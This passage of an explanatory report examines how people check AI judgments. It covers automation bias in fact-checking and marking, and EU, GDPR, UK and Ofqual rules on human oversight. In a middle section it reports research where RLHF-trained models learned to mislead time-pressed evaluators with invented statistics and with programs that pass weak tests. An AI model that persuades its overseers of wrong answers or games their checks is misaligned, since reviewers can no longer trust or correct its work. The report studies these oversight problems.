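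The AI gave up to 50 verdicts on each sentence, and the share that agreed was used as its confidence. On the 280 sentences (15% of the set) where this share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, even though the workers were less accurate than the AI on the whole set. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave about the best result on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on a new set.

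They then tested nine ways of helping workers with the difficult sentences. Accuracy improved significantly only when workers saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. The table shows why this worked better than showing everything.

| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
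| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Workers who saw the reasoning and the verdict followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, even though warnings in several places on their screens said the information could be misleading. For someone checking an LLM judge's rejection, the equivalent would be to see the passage the judge objected to before the objection itself.

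With the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Some of this improvement may be due to practice, because the workers who saw the quotations came from the same pool as the earlier ones and many could have done the task before. In a later round, unassisted workers had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the combined system reached 90.3% without assistance. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made workers less accurate, so a design that suits new checkers may hinder experienced ones.

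People can also trust an AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, so making them more suspicious of the AI would not have helped. They also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent evidence, even though the two overlapped.

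In education, the clearest benefit is in feedback rather than marks. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* describes a randomised trial with 354 students, in which an AI suggested comments on essays and teaching assistants could keep, edit or discard them. Students who received this feedback revised their essays better than those whose feedback came from people alone, a gain of about the difference between the 50th and 70th percentiles. The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgments against the marking rubric and corrected the other 12%. Some of the judgments they agreed with may still have been wrong, because assistants who saw the AI's judgment first may have let errors stand.

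### Evaluators misled by a trained model

Work is harder to check if it was shaped to win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for answers that people are likely to approve of, usually as scored by a second model trained to predict people's ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing.

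The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They rewarded the models for programs that passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong answers.

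| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. Some of the wrong answers cited invented statistics, and some faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't being lazy. But the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so three minutes was not enough to check an argument against the whole story.

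Later work has weakened the conclusion that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the stories. The model in training saw only versions cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore reward an argument for being persuasive but hardly for being correct. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, but the 2024 paper does not mention it.

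Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with the full stories, a newer model and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, which it had done in the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but it may not explain all of the original result.

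Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is still a valid measurement of how those evaluators treated those answers. It shows that a model can mislead people under time pressure if it has learned to argue for answers without the information needed to determine them. It is poor evidence of how often normal training produces such a model, though Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is real.

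### What the rules require of the checker

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, along with those that decide admissions or watch for cheating in exams. The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it. The school or university must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

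The Act does not require a person to decide every mark, and it sets no size for a sample check. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The duty to stay aware of automation bias also looks weak, because workers in the DeepMind experiment deferred to the AI despite repeated warnings.

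The Act has lighter rules for some supporting uses. One example in its preamble is a system that checks a teacher's completed marks for departures from that teacher's usual pattern. Such a system can fall outside the high-risk class if it does not replace or influence the teacher's assessment without proper human review. Institutions therefore have a legal reason, as well as a psychological one, to have the teacher mark first.

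These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as marking. A university should check the current consolidated text of the Act before planning around either date.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A final exam mark that determines a university place would probably qualify, but a practice quiz would not. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

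A person's signature on the final mark may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was an automated decision where lenders drew strongly on it, even though the lender made the final choice. If courts apply the same reasoning to education, a university whose staff almost always confirm the AI's mark could struggle to argue that a person decided it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than the GDPR, but it keeps the right to human intervention, and its test for automated decisions includes whether any human involvement was meaningful.

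Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, said in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its rules. That does not rule out using AI as a second marker or to look for inconsistent marks.

OpRaise's report on university essays similarly recommends that a person always decide the final mark, according to Zhang (2026) in *学术评判中，“AI考官”能被委以重任吗*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The AI could look for errors or flag essays for a person to recheck when its mark differs greatly from the human one. For that comparison to be useful, the marker has to grade the essay before seeing the AI's mark.

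Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) reports on a British trial supported by Jisc, a technology body for colleges and universities. The trial found a tension between using AI marking tools and keeping academics in control, and its first results suggest that AI marking might not save academics any time in the long run.

| Rule or position | What it asks of people |
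|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Trained overseers who can override the system, but no set sample and no human decision on every mark |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human decision where the effects are significant, or, under some exceptions, human intervention and a right to contest |
| Ofqual | A human marker, because AI cannot be the only one |
| OpRaise | A human decision on every final mark |
| Texas state tests | Human scoring of a random sample, and human rescoring on request |

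A right of appeal gives weaker protection than a final human decision, because students will rarely contest a mark that is too generous and may not recognise one that is too harsh. Anchoring is also a problem if the person who hears the appeal sees the disputed mark first. None of the rules in the table requires that person to mark the work before seeing the original mark, but an institution could easily add this requirement.
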